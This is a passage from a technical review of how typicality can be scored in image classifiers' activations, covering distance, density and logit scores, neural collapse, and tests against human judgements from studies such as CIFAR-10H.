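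### Angle and distance to the class mean

Cosine similarity measures the angle between a picture's activation vector h and the class mean μ:

cosine = (h · μ) / (length of h × length of μ).

The cosine between a picture's vector and a category's mean equals 1 when the two point the same way, whatever their lengths. Using it assumes that only a vector's direction carries information about the category. Three of the four pictures lie in the same direction as A's mean, so they all score 1, including the borderline one. The example exaggerates this weakness because its two categories lie in opposite directions. If B's mean were at (0, 2), a picture halfway between the categories, at (1, 1), would have a cosine of 0.71 to each.

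Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Its square is the sum of the squared differences between h and μ:

squared distance = (h₁ − μ₁)² + (h₂ − μ₂)² + ...

The simplest prototype score, which is still in use, measures how close an input lies to the central tendency of its category. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) treats an ImageNet picture as more prototypical the closer it lies to its category's average. Euclidean distance assumes that a one-unit difference matters equally in every direction.

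Mahalanobis distance drops that assumption by taking the category's spread into account. Its square is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance in each direction and how the directions vary together. If they are uncorrelated, the formula just divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction before adding them up. If mugs vary a lot in colour but little in shape, for example, an unusual colour then counts for less than an unusual shape.

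In the example the variances are all 1, so the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances are equal. If the vertical variance were 4 instead, the odd picture's squared Mahalanobis distance would fall from 16 to 4, and it would rank as more typical than the exaggerated picture, which stays at 9. *MahaVar* (2026) states the usual assumption behind the score, that each category forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around its mean and that all the clouds share one covariance matrix.

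### Similarity to individual training images

A category may have no single centre. Mugs, for example, might form one cluster of plain mugs and another of novelty mugs, with few in between. Exemplar scores allow for this by comparing a picture with the stored members of the category rather than their average.

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, put both kinds of score into one framework. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance. A prototype model measures the similarity to the class mean, while an exemplar model adds up the similarities to all the members. The table uses a version in which each training image contributes

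exp(−squared distance / 2).

The central picture has a squared distance of 2 from each of A's four training images, so its score is 4 × e⁻¹, or 1.47. Dividing this sum by the number of images and a constant gives a kernel density estimate. The estimate is the total height, at the picture's position, of small Gaussian bumps centered on each training image.

The width of the bumps is a free choice, and it can change the ranking. At a width of 1, as in the table, summed similarity ranks the four pictures in the same order as distance to the class mean. At half that width, the borderline picture scores 0.075 and the central one 0.073. The central picture scores lower because none of the training images is at the centre.

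Nearest-neighbour distance has the same property. The borderline picture is 1.28 from its closest training image, and the central one is 1.41 from its closest. When the score uses only the closest image, one unusual training photograph can also have a large effect. If the training set contained one mug shaped like a pig, another pig-shaped mug could score as highly typical. Researchers therefore often use the distance to the k-th closest image, or the average distance to several of the closest images.

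In their more flexible models, Battleday and colleagues calculated distances using the variances that best predicted how people categorised the pictures. They did not estimate the variances from the activations. This is reasonable for modelling people, but a good fit then does not show that the network had the human structure by itself. To test the network, researchers should estimate the variances from its activations alone.

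### Logit and confidence

Lake and colleagues called the logit, w · h + b, "raw typicality" and the softmax probability "contrast typicality", because softmax penalises a picture for high scores in other categories. They reasoned that if the weights store a prototype of the category, the logit measures how similar the picture is to it. But the logit is not highest at the prototype. In the example, the exaggerated picture has a logit of 8, while the class mean has a logit of 2.

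These logits come from the distances. The squared distance to a class mean expands to

|h|² − 2(μ · h) + |μ|²,

where |h| is the length of h. Multiplying by −½ gives μ · h − |μ|²/2 − |h|²/2. The first two terms are a logit, with the class mean as the weights and −|μ|²/2 as the constant. For A, that makes the logit 2 × (first number) − 2. The last term, −|h|²/2, is the same for every category, so it has no effect on the choice between them, and softmax would cancel it anyway. That term is the only one that differs between the central picture, where |h|² is 4, and the odd one, where it is 20.

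Confidence therefore depends on how much closer a picture is to one class mean than to the other. With equally common categories,

log-odds for A over B = (squared distance to B − squared distance to A) / 2.

The central picture has squared distances of 16 and 0, and the odd picture has squared distances of 32 and 16. Both pairs give log-odds of 8 and a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 0.9997.

If A were nine times as common as B, all the log-odds would rise by log 9, about 2.2. The borderline picture's confidence would go from 0.69 to 0.95, even though the picture and its distances stayed the same.

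Real networks have the same limitation in many more dimensions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence is a single number, so for any given picture it changes fastest in one direction. Small movements at right angles to that direction leave it almost unchanged. ViT-B/16, a common network, has 768 numbers in its penultimate layer, so 767 dimensions are at right angles to the fastest direction. That direction differs from picture to picture, so the result holds only near each picture's activations. It also doesn't establish that the other 767 dimensions contain anything useful.

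A trained classifier's weights can differ from its class means. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured this mismatch. On average, it was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13, an older type of network that they trained from scratch, but between 0.85 and 1.27 for fine-tuned vision transformers. Treating the weights as a stored prototype is therefore much easier to justify for VGG-13 than for the vision transformers.

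### The atypicality score

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x|y).

P(x|y) is the density of category y at x, or how common inputs like x are among the members of y. The score is high when x is rare even in the category where it fits best. The logarithm is needed because densities in many dimensions are extremely small.

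The true densities are unknown, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate them from the penultimate-layer activations of the training images. They fit one Gaussian per category, with separate means and a shared covariance matrix. With this estimate, a(x) is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, plus a constant. In two dimensions with identity covariance, the constant is log 2π, or 1.84, so the odd picture scores 16/2 + 1.84 = 9.84.

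The score uses the nearest class mean, which is not always the mean of the correct category. A picture of an A located at (−2, 0) would score 1.84, as low as the central picture, because its activations are typical of a B. A mug that looks like a bucket would have a low atypicality score for the same reason. For comparing scores with people's ratings of mugs, the distance to the mug mean is the better choice.

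*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes a variant called the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set. In the example, that Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 5 and a vertical variance of 1. The odd picture's squared distance from it is 16.8 and the central picture's is 0.8. Subtracting these cancels the distance in the direction that makes the odd picture odd, so both pictures score −0.8.

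### An early model with weighted features

In *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021) made an early attempt to build a typicality score directly on Rosch's theory. They started from the fact that a plain average weights every member and feature equally, whereas Rosch had found that some members and attributes matter more than others.

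They therefore built each prototype only from typical images. Since large image collections had no typicality ratings, they counted an image as typical if the network classified it with at least 98% confidence. They also weighted each feature by the classifier's own weight for it:

prototypical distance = |w₁| × |h₁ − μ₁| + |w₂| × |h₂ − μ₂| + ...

Features that the classifier relies on for a category thus count for more in the typicality score, much as common attributes did in Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score. The two scores are only loosely alike, because a classifier gives a feature a large weight if it helps to separate the categories. That weight is closer to the feature's cue validity than to the number of members that share it.

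Both choices have problems in the four-point example. The 98% threshold would exclude only the borderline picture and count the odd and exaggerated ones as typical. The weights for A are (2, 0), so the prototypical distances are 0 for the central picture, 6 for the exaggerated one and 3.6 for the borderline one. The odd picture also gets 0, because the vertical direction has no weight. Weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, but the score will still be small for pictures that are unusual only in features the classifier hardly uses.

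Vidal Pino and colleagues argued that the logit is a poor typicality score. In their ImageNet experiments, pictures with the same logit but different prototypical distances looked visibly different, while pictures with the same distance seemed about equally representative. The two measures were only weakly correlated (between −0.3 and 0.3). However, they judged the pictures by eye, looking at examples such as the five nearest to a prototype and the five furthest from it, and had no human ratings to check against.

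They also replaced the last layer of several classifiers with one that uses the prototypical distance. In a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, average accuracy rose from 69.5% to over 73%. The distance evidently helps tell categories apart, but a score can do that well without ranking the members of a category as people would.

### Layer

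The penultimate layer is a sensible default for computing typicality scores because the network's confidence is computed from the same activations, so any disagreement between the two comes from their formulas. Earlier layers respond to simpler features such as edges and textures, and an average of those may capture little of what makes a mug typical.

Earlier convolutional layers produce a grid of activations for each feature, with one value for each position in the picture. If the researcher keeps the whole grid, a mug on the left of the picture has different activations from the same mug on the right. Averaging over the grid removes that difference but also discards information about how the parts are arranged.

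The researcher should fix the layer in advance or choose it on a separate set of pictures, because trying every layer and reporting the one that best matches the human ratings inflates the correlation. With 16 mugs, the best of seven unrelated scores would have a correlation of about 0.35 on average by chance. Neighbouring layers are related, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

### Centring and vector length

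Cosine similarity depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to the second number of every activation vector in the example would leave all the distances between pictures the same, but the cosines to A's mean would change to 0.965 for the exaggerated picture, 0.984 for the borderline one and 0.998 for the odd one. The odd picture would move from last place to second. Even B's class mean would have a cosine of 0.92 to A's.

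Many networks set negative activations to zero, so their activation vectors point in broadly similar directions and the cosines between them are high. Subtracting the average vector of all the training images before computing the cosine fixes this, and in the example it restores the original values. Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances don't need this step because they already subtract the class mean.

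Müller and Hein found a different problem, caused by the length of the vectors, while studying out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting pictures that belong to none of the network's categories. If a category's vectors followed a Gaussian distribution in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all would have almost the same length. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the lengths varied far more, both within and between categories.

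Pictures with short activation vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they belonged to any category. Plain black pictures tend to produce short activation vectors, so the score often failed to flag them.

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. They set the detection threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images and measured the share of out-of-distribution images it wrongly accepted. For SwinV2-B, this share fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on one carefully cleaned test collection. Averaged over 44 networks and five collections, it fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, though three networks did worse.

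These results are about foreign pictures, so they don't show that dividing by length improves a ranking of mugs. Length may reflect how clearly a picture shows its category's features, which could be part of typicality. In the example, dividing by length moves the central, exaggerated and borderline pictures to (1, 0), leaving only the odd one distinct. A researcher should therefore compute the ranking both ways and check how much it changes.

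### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for a layer with 512 numbers has 131,328 distinct entries. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per category, which is too few to estimate that many entries well. In the larger network ResNet-50, the layer has 2,048 numbers, which is more than the number of images per category, so the matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed.

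The usual solution is to pool the deviations from the class means across all categories and estimate one shared matrix, which on ImageNet uses more than a million images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they do this because of the number of samples needed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also adds 0.00001 to each variance, which guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. Battleday and colleagues keep only the variances and treat the directions as uncorrelated, which leaves 512 numbers to estimate instead of 131,328.

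Sharing a matrix assumes that all categories are equally varied. Müller and Hein tested this with a measure that is zero when every category's spread matches the shared one. For SwinV2-B, it was 0.26 and fell to 0.12 after they divided the vectors by their lengths. It was 0.05 for a vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis score already worked well. If teapots vary more than bananas, a shared matrix makes ordinary teapots look less typical than ordinary bananas. When the categories differ only in overall spread, the ranking among the teapots stays the same, and only comparisons between categories are unreliable.

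Principal component analysis (PCA) also reduces how many numbers the researcher has to estimate. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and the researcher keeps those and drops the rest. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did this with convolutional networks, the Mahalanobis score detected foreign pictures better in 50 of 64 comparisons.

The directions that PCA drops may be the ones that matter for typicality. Vidal Pino and colleagues object to PCA because it can remove features that distinguish the members of a category, such as flight among birds. In the four-point example, the horizontal direction has the most variance overall, but keeping only that direction would move the odd picture to the same place as the central one.

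### Distances in many dimensions

In the two-dimensional example, about 39% of a category's pictures would lie within a distance of 1 from the class mean. In 512 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, practically none would. Each dimension adds an average of 1 to the squared distance, so the squared distances average 512, and nearly all the pictures lie between about 21 and 24 from the mean. Activations in real networks are correlated, which weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

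Hardly any real pictures have activations near the class mean. A picture very close to the mean would get nearly the best possible score under a Gaussian model, yet it would be unusual because it deviates so little from the average. The distances of ordinary pictures from the mean also vary little relative to their size, so noise in the estimated mean and covariance can easily reorder pictures in the middle of the ranking.

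A raw distance of 22 means little by itself. Reporting how a picture's distance ranks among those of held-out pictures of the same category is more informative. Shin and Kim similarly convert each distance to a percentile among correctly classified validation pictures. If a picture is much closer to the mean than all the others, the researcher should look at it before calling it the best example.

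*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses cosine similarity to the nearest class mean instead of direct density estimates, which it describes as unreliable for the high-dimensional vectors of DINOv2, a network trained without labels.

### Newer density estimates

Recent work suggests that nearest neighbours are the safest way to estimate a density from a classifier's activations. Shin and Kim compared several methods on five networks, after using PCA to remove the 512 directions with the most variance. They measured how far the remaining activations were from Gaussian using excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and rises when extreme values are more common. The median was 0.12 for ViT-B/16 and 0.24 for DINOv2, but between 1.0 and 2.1 for the transformer Swin-B and the convolutional networks.

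No single Gaussian model suited all of these networks. For Swin-B and the convolutional networks, giving each category its own covariance matrix worked worse than sharing one, and using mixtures of several Gaussians did not eliminate the difference. The distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted category was the best estimate for Swin-B and the convolutional networks, and close to the best for the others.

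Shin and Kim judged the estimates by how well they separated correct answers from errors, not by human ratings. Removing the leading directions also changes what the score measures. In the four-point example, only the vertical direction would remain, where the odd picture is 4 from the class mean and the other three are at 0. Vidal Pino and colleagues' weighting does the opposite and keeps only the horizontal direction. A network might well encode much of what people mean by a good example of a mug in the directions that Shin and Kim remove, so it seems wiser to start with the full activation vector when comparing scores with human typicality.

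Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, also use nearest neighbours, but turn the distance into a density for each category:

density = η / (V × rᵈ).

Here η is a fixed share of the category's training images, r is the distance within which that share lies, d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Using a share instead of a fixed number of neighbours makes large and small categories comparable.

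They compute two scores from these densities. An ambiguity score compares the predicted category with its strongest alternative, and an atypicality score measures how well the predicted category's own training images support the prediction. Of the four pictures, the ambiguity score would pick out the borderline one, and the atypicality score would pick out the odd one.

The exponent d makes the formula very sensitive to small differences in distance when there are many dimensions. In 512 dimensions, being 1% closer to one category than to another multiplies the density ratio by 1.01⁵¹², or about 163. Small errors in the distances can therefore produce near-certainty about which category a picture belongs to. Ranking pictures within one category avoids the problem, because the density always falls as r rises, so the ranking depends only on r.

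## Testing whether a learned category is centred on a prototype

Images can always be ranked by their distance from a class mean, even when the class is meaningless. For example, if a researcher averages the activation vectors of a hundred pictures picked at random from ImageNet, one picture will be nearest to the average, but that doesn't make it the best example of any category.

A claim that a category is centred on a prototype, meaning a central tendency, needs tests that the category could fail. The typicality ranking should persist after retraining and with new photographs, networks that never learned the category should not fully reproduce it, and the pictures should form one cluster.

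### Repeating the ranking

The researcher trains several networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training pictures, then ranks the same held-out mugs with each network and correlates the rankings for every pair. Running the same pictures through one network twice is uninformative because it gives the same activations.

If the rankings from five networks have an average pairwise correlation of 0.6, then, as with human raters, one network's ranking has a reliability of 0.6. Its expected correlation with even a perfect measure is therefore about √0.6, or 0.77. Averaging the scores of all five networks raises the reliability to 5 × 0.6 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or 0.88. If the average correlation were only 0.1, a single network's ranking would mostly reflect its particular training run.

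Networks can score alike on a summary measure even when they group individual pictures differently. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad categories made from narrower ImageNet ones, then tested whether clustering the activations within each broad category recovered the narrower ones. Different training runs recovered them about equally well, but often grouped different pictures together. For most layers of VGG-16, the adjusted Rand index between runs, which is 1 for identical clusterings and 0 for unrelated ones, was fairly low. A researcher comparing how networks represent mugs therefore has to compare the ranks of individual mugs as well as their average spread.

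The ranking should also stay similar when the images change. New photographs of the same mugs are a harder test of this than recomputing the class mean from another half of the training images, because two averages of about 650 pictures will nearly coincide whatever the structure of the category. If a mug ranks third in one photograph and eightieth in the next, the score mostly reflects the photograph.

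### Untrained and shuffled-label networks

Even with random weights, an untrained network's activations depend on the picture. Two dark, cluttered photographs tend to produce similar activations, as do two bright ones with plain backgrounds. Different untrained networks may therefore place the same mugs near the mean simply because those photographs look ordinary. A partial correlation can show whether trained networks still rank the mugs similarly after controlling for the untrained networks' rankings.

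A second control is a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them. It has had as much training as the real classifier, but it can't have learned from the labels what a mug is. The researcher averages its activations for real mugs and ranks the held-out mugs as before. Any resulting order comes from the pictures, the architecture and the training method. If the real classifier gives nearly the same order, learning the category has contributed little to that order.

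*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites an earlier experiment with random labels to support the view that training images can cluster around their class means regardless of what they show. A tight cluster of training images is therefore not evidence that the category has any structure of its own.

### One cluster or several

A class mean is a poor prototype if the category has several centres. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) gives an example from VGG-16's representation of fireboats. With one prototype per category, it found only boats spraying water. With two or four, separate prototypes appeared for boats that were spraying and boats that were not. The mean of two such clusters can fall between them, where there are hardly any fireboats.

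Lampel, Klein and Sager (2026), in *ProtoSeam*, looked for second clusters in all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They used a ResNet-34 trained with a method that pulls every image towards a single learned centre for its category. For each category, they measured how far 150 training images lay from the class mean, and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of two to those distances. They flagged a category if the smaller part of the mixture held at least 15% of the weight and the two parts were at least two standard deviations apart. The test flagged 706 categories. Hard disks, for example, formed one cluster for disks inside computers and another for portable ones.

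A test that uses only distances to the mean can be wrong in both directions. If a category consists of two equal, tight clusters at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), its mean is (0, 0) and every picture lies about 3 away from it. The distances form a single group, so the category passes even though it has two clusters. A category with a dense centre and a loose fringe of odd examples can produce two groups of distances without having a second cluster. A strong typicality gradient might also look like this, so 706 is not the number of categories without a prototype.

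However, the split seems to reflect a real difference between the categories. On all 1,000 categories, the best version of the one-centre method reached about 71.3% accuracy, against 73.2% for ordinary training. On the 294 unflagged categories, it did better than ordinary training, with 86.6% against 85.8%.

A more direct test is to fit one Gaussian, and then mixtures of several, to the activation vectors, usually after reducing their dimensions with PCA. The researcher then compares how well each model predicts the activations of held-out pictures, because adding clusters nearly always improves the fit to the pictures used for fitting.

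Classification accuracy gives a less direct indication. Westerhoff, Atefi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Weight Imprinting*, used four pretrained networks to classify categories from other datasets without further training. Average accuracy was 86.79% when each category was represented by its mean, and 91.06% when it was represented by 20 centres found by k-means clustering. But *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018) found no such gain when the network and its prototypes were trained together on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.70% with one prototype per category, and between 90.37% and 90.67% with two to five.

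The most likely explanation is that training on a category's label pulls its pictures into one cluster, whereas pictures from an unfamiliar category stay more scattered. Better accuracy with 20 centres doesn't prove that there are 20 clusters, because several centres can describe a single long or curved cluster better than one centre does.

The contents of the category also matter. In one experiment, Nguyen and Kornblith used 13 broad categories, each containing four narrower ones, and compared this natural grouping with a random one. Clustering recovered the narrower categories much better when the grouping was random. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that a network can rely on shared features when the members of a category look alike, but has to learn separate features when they don't. A single prototype is therefore more plausible for mugs than for furniture, which includes both lamps and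 sofas.

### How training could create a gradient

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show how a typicality gradient can arise from the statistics of items and their features. They study a deep linear network, which has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds. The input identifies an item, such as a robin, and the network learns to output the item's features, such as feathers.

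The theory starts with a table of which items have which features. Singular value decomposition splits the table into independent patterns. Each pattern has a strength s, and gives every item a coordinate v and every feature a weight u. If the table contains birds and fish, one pattern may separate the two. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for that distinction as its coordinate v on that pattern. Typical birds have large positive values, typical fish have large negative ones, and a rose is near zero.

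An item's typicality is also a weighted sum of its features:

v = (sum of the weights u of the item's features) / (P × s),

where P is the number of items. The formula is written here for features that an item either has or lacks. In an invented example with four animals, P × s is 1.59 for the pattern that separates birds from fish.

| Animal | Features, with weights | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | feathers (0.78), flies (0.51) | 0.81 |
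| Penguin | feathers (0.78), swims (−0.10) | 0.43 |
| Salmon | swims (−0.10), scales (−0.36) | −0.29 |
| Trout | swims (−0.10), scales (−0.36) | −0.29 |

The score resembles Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance measure, but its weights come from the whole table, and nobody has to say in advance which animals are birds. Swimming counts slightly against the penguin because the fish swim too, so the score includes contrast with a rival category.

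Conversely, a feature's weight is the sum of the typicalities of the items that have it, again divided by P × s. For feathers, that is (0.81 + 0.43)/1.59, or 0.78. Saxe and colleagues call the full set of weights the category's prototype. It is a kind of central tendency in which typical members count for more, so the robin contributes almost twice as much as the penguin.

The link to performance follows from the definition. This pattern contributes u × s × v to the network's output for a feature, so for any feature the robin's contribution is about 1.9 times the penguin's (0.81/0.43). Any performance measure that improves as this contribution grows will be better for the robin.

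In the theory, all the items start training at almost the same position in the hidden layer. As the network learns the distinction, their coordinates spread out in proportion to v, so their order stays the same while the differences grow. Stronger patterns appear earlier. The theory therefore predicts that training produces the gradient, and the comparison with untrained networks is meant to detect this.

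This is hard to apply to image classifiers for two reasons. First, the most typical items are at the extremes of the axis, not near the class mean. In the earlier four-point example comparing scores, the exaggerated picture would be more typical than the central one. Second, the linear network had to output features that differ between robins and penguins, whereas a classifier with a single "bird" label has to give the same answer for both.

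### How training could erase a gradient

Training can also weaken a typicality gradient through neural collapse, the bunching of training images around their class means described earlier. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that when networks continue training after they make no errors on the training set, the variation in activations within each category becomes negligible. The classifier then behaves as if it picked the nearest class mean. If the same happened with new pictures, every picture of a mug would produce practically the same activations, leaving no gradient to measure.

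Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether it does. They divided the average squared distance of pictures from their own class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. This ratio is 2/4, or 0.5, for the eight training images in the earlier example of categories A and B, and it would be zero under complete collapse.

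Hui and colleagues trained several networks on five datasets, including CIFAR-10, and continued well past the point of zero training error. The ratio for training images often, but not always, came close to zero. The ratio for held-out images did not become negligible in any setting. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, variation fell among the held-out images and rose among the training images. A larger training set may therefore leave less variation to rank among held-out images, but it doesn't remove it.

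They also explain why complete collapse on new pictures is implausible. Their definition requires it to occur for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten pictures would have to place every new picture exactly at the correct category's point. That would make it as accurate as any classifier could be.

Many networks don't reach collapse even on their training images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces, even after more than three times the usual training time. The measures of collapse for training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) found collapse on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the average spread was about 0.00075 of the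 length of the class mean. On harder datasets, considerable variation remained, and the amount differed between categories.

A researcher should therefore report the ratio for both training and held-out images alongside any ranking. A small ratio on held-out images suggests that the ranking depends on tiny differences, though these may still carry information.

### Structure that survives collapse

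Yang and colleagues showed that tiny differences between a network's activations can be very informative. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters, but the two original categories still formed separate groups within each cluster, even after 1,000 passes through the training set.

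To measure how much information remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions and split each cluster in two with k-means. They then trained a linear classifier on the original activations, using the ten groups as labels. With the groups matched to category names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy, the classifier scored over 93% on the CIFAR-10 test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on the original labels. The fine structure was therefore present in held-out images too.

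The result was weaker for categories that look alike. With the official broad categories of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from buses and trains, while crabs and lobsters mixed together. The VGG networks didn't show the fine structure even with the merged CIFAR-10 categories.

This predicts that held-out images of a varied category will form subgroups, while those of a more uniform category will form a more continuous cloud. Subgroups wouldn't establish a typicality gradient, though, because a network can separate airplanes from dogs within a merged category without placing typical dogs differently from atypical ones.

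*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), a theoretical analysis, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It assumes that members of a broad category share some features and that each narrower kind also has features of its own. A network trained only on easy pictures with broad labels learns the shared features and almost none of the specific ones, so it does poorly on hard test pictures that it could have recognised by their specific features. This suggests that a held-out mug with few of the usual features would produce a weak response in the dimensions that matter for "mug". Its representation might lie far from the class mean, but the network would have learned little about what kind of mug it is.

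The two results are compatible because merged categories combine things that share few features, such as airplanes and dogs, so the network has to learn separate features for each. Ordinary categories are closer to the theory's assumptions. Nguyen and Kornblith's comparison of natural and random groupings fits both.

Variation may also move elsewhere in the network. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examined connectomes, which are maps of which units are active together. As each category's last-layer activations collapsed, its connectomes became more variable. The added variation may not be related to typicality, but it is a reason to check earlier layers before concluding that a network has no typicality gradient.

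### Prototype, exemplar and decision boundary

Even a stable ranking from a single cluster is compatible with more than one theory of categories. The theories differ on what the best example is.

| Theory | Best example | Model used by Inbar and Golan |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The picture nearest to the class mean | One round Gaussian per category |
| Exemplar | The picture with the most category members close by | A small Gaussian around each training picture |
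| Decision boundary | The picture furthest on the category's side of the boundary | The logit of a linear classifier |

In the four-point example, the prototype theory favours the central picture, and the decision-boundary theory favours the exaggerated one. The exemplar theory can favour either the central or the borderline picture, depending on how quickly similarity falls with distance.

The first two theories are hard to tell apart when a category is one round Gaussian cloud. With enough training pictures, the places with the most close neighbours are also nearest to the mean, so both theories rank pictures by typicality in the same order. Their rankings differ when the category has several clusters, as with the fireboats.

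A classifier's last layer separates categories with linear boundaries, because its logits are linear functions of the layer's inputs. It is still unclear how the pictures are arranged within those boundaries, and which arrangement best predicts people's judgements. The two studies below address the second question. A prototype model could predict those judgements well even if the network's activations don't form a single cluster.

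### Human labels for CIFAR-10 pictures

Laboratory studies with simple artificial shapes have mostly favoured exemplar models, which can describe categories with complicated boundaries. Battleday and colleagues tested whether the same is true for photographs. They collected CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 labels from 2,570 people for the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. People labelled each picture by choosing one of the ten category names, and each picture received about 50 labels.

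They represented each picture in five ways: as raw pixels, as hand-designed descriptions of local edges, and as activations from three neural networks. Two of the networks, AlexNet and DenseNet, had trained on CIFAR-10 labels. The third, BiGAN, had learned without labels. Within each representation, prototype and exemplar models calculated how similar a picture was to each category. The predicted share of people choosing a category was

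similarityᵞ / (sum of similarityᵞ over all ten categories),

where γ controls how strongly people favour the most similar category. If a picture had similarities of 0.6 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.1 to deer, and practically none to the others, then γ = 2 would predict that 78% of people would choose cat.

The representation mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Models using AlexNet or DenseNet predicted people's choices well, while those using pixels, edges or BiGAN predicted them poorly. BiGAN has convolutional layers like the other two networks, so the difference is more likely due to the labels used in training than to the architecture.

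Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, although they compare a picture with one average per category rather than with up to 1,000 individual pictures. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common choice two percentage points more often than the exemplar model did. Both kinds of model outperformed the network's own probabilities by the most on pictures that people disagreed about.

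Battleday and colleagues give two possible reasons for the tie between prototype and exemplar models, one of which is the number of dimensions. In simulations with complicated categories and few dimensions, the advantage of exemplar models grew with the number of training examples. In many dimensions, both models did equally well given enough examples, because a simple boundary has more ways to separate the categories.

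The other reason is that AlexNet and DenseNet had been trained to make categories separable by linear boundaries, which favours prototype models whatever structure people use. Battleday and colleagues point out that the prototype and exemplar models also tied when given pixels or edges, which were not designed to make categories linearly separable. This only partly answers the objection, because both models predicted people's categorisations poorly from those representations, so the tie is little evidence about which model is right.

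CIFAR-10H has the weakness of label agreement described earlier when it is used to test typicality. People agreed on the labels for most of the pictures, so the labels give little basis for ranking those pictures by typicality.

### Choosing the best and worst of five

Inbar and Golan tested the three theories on the typicality judgements described earlier, which were best and worst choices from sets of five photographs. They took activations from five vision transformers. One was trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The others were CLIP and SLIP, which learn from pictures with captions, and SimCLR and DINOv2, which learn from pictures alone. Combining each network with each of the three category models in the table gave 15 models.

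After PCA reduced the activations to 500 dimensions, each model learned its categories from ImageNet pictures and then scored the five photographs in each set. For each of the 20 possible best–worst pairs, the researchers subtracted the worst photograph's score from the best one's, then used softmax to turn the 20 differences into probabilities.

The prototype model using activations from the ImageNet classifier had the highest accuracy across the 785 categories. It predicted 15.3% of the choices, which is about 37% of the way from chance (5%) to the noise ceiling (32.75%). But no model was significantly better than all the others, so the result only weakly favours prototypes.

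The decision-boundary models classified ImageNet pictures considerably better than the prototype and exemplar models but had no clear advantage on typicality.

The likelier explanation for the tie is that none of the 15 models closely matches how people judge typicality and they fall short by similar amounts, not that they made practically the same predictions. Inbar and Golan tested this by replacing the human choices with choices simulated from one model's probabilities, testing all 15 models on them, and repeating this with each model as the source. Each time, only the model that had generated the choices reached the noise ceiling. The photographs and the number of choices were therefore enough, in principle, to identify the right model if it was among the 15.

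### What a best fit proves

Model recovery means checking whether a comparison can identify a model known to be right. This becomes harder when each model can be adjusted to fit the human data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, studied this with 20 vision models and a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out.

They first fitted a linear transformation of each model's activations to 4.5 million human choices. This transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the dimensions, and it has 589,824 weights for a layer with 768 numbers. They then used each transformed model in turn to generate artificial choices as random as people's. Finally, they fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch and recorded which one predicted new choices best.

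With little data, the comparison often selected the wrong model. More data helped, but even with millions of choices it selected the right one less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The errors were systematic, and some models tended to be selected for data that others had generated. Avitan and Golan attribute these errors mainly to the transformation, which changes the distances between pictures and can make different models more alike.

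This affects the two earlier studies differently. Inbar and Golan did not fit the activations to typicality judgements in their main comparison, so their recovery test applies to the models they compared. Battleday and colleagues did fit their more flexible models to human choices, but with one weight per dimension, or one per dimension and category, which allows far less freedom than a full linear transformation. The tie they found between prototypes and exemplars might still be partly due to that freedom, and a recovery test on CIFAR-10H would show how much.

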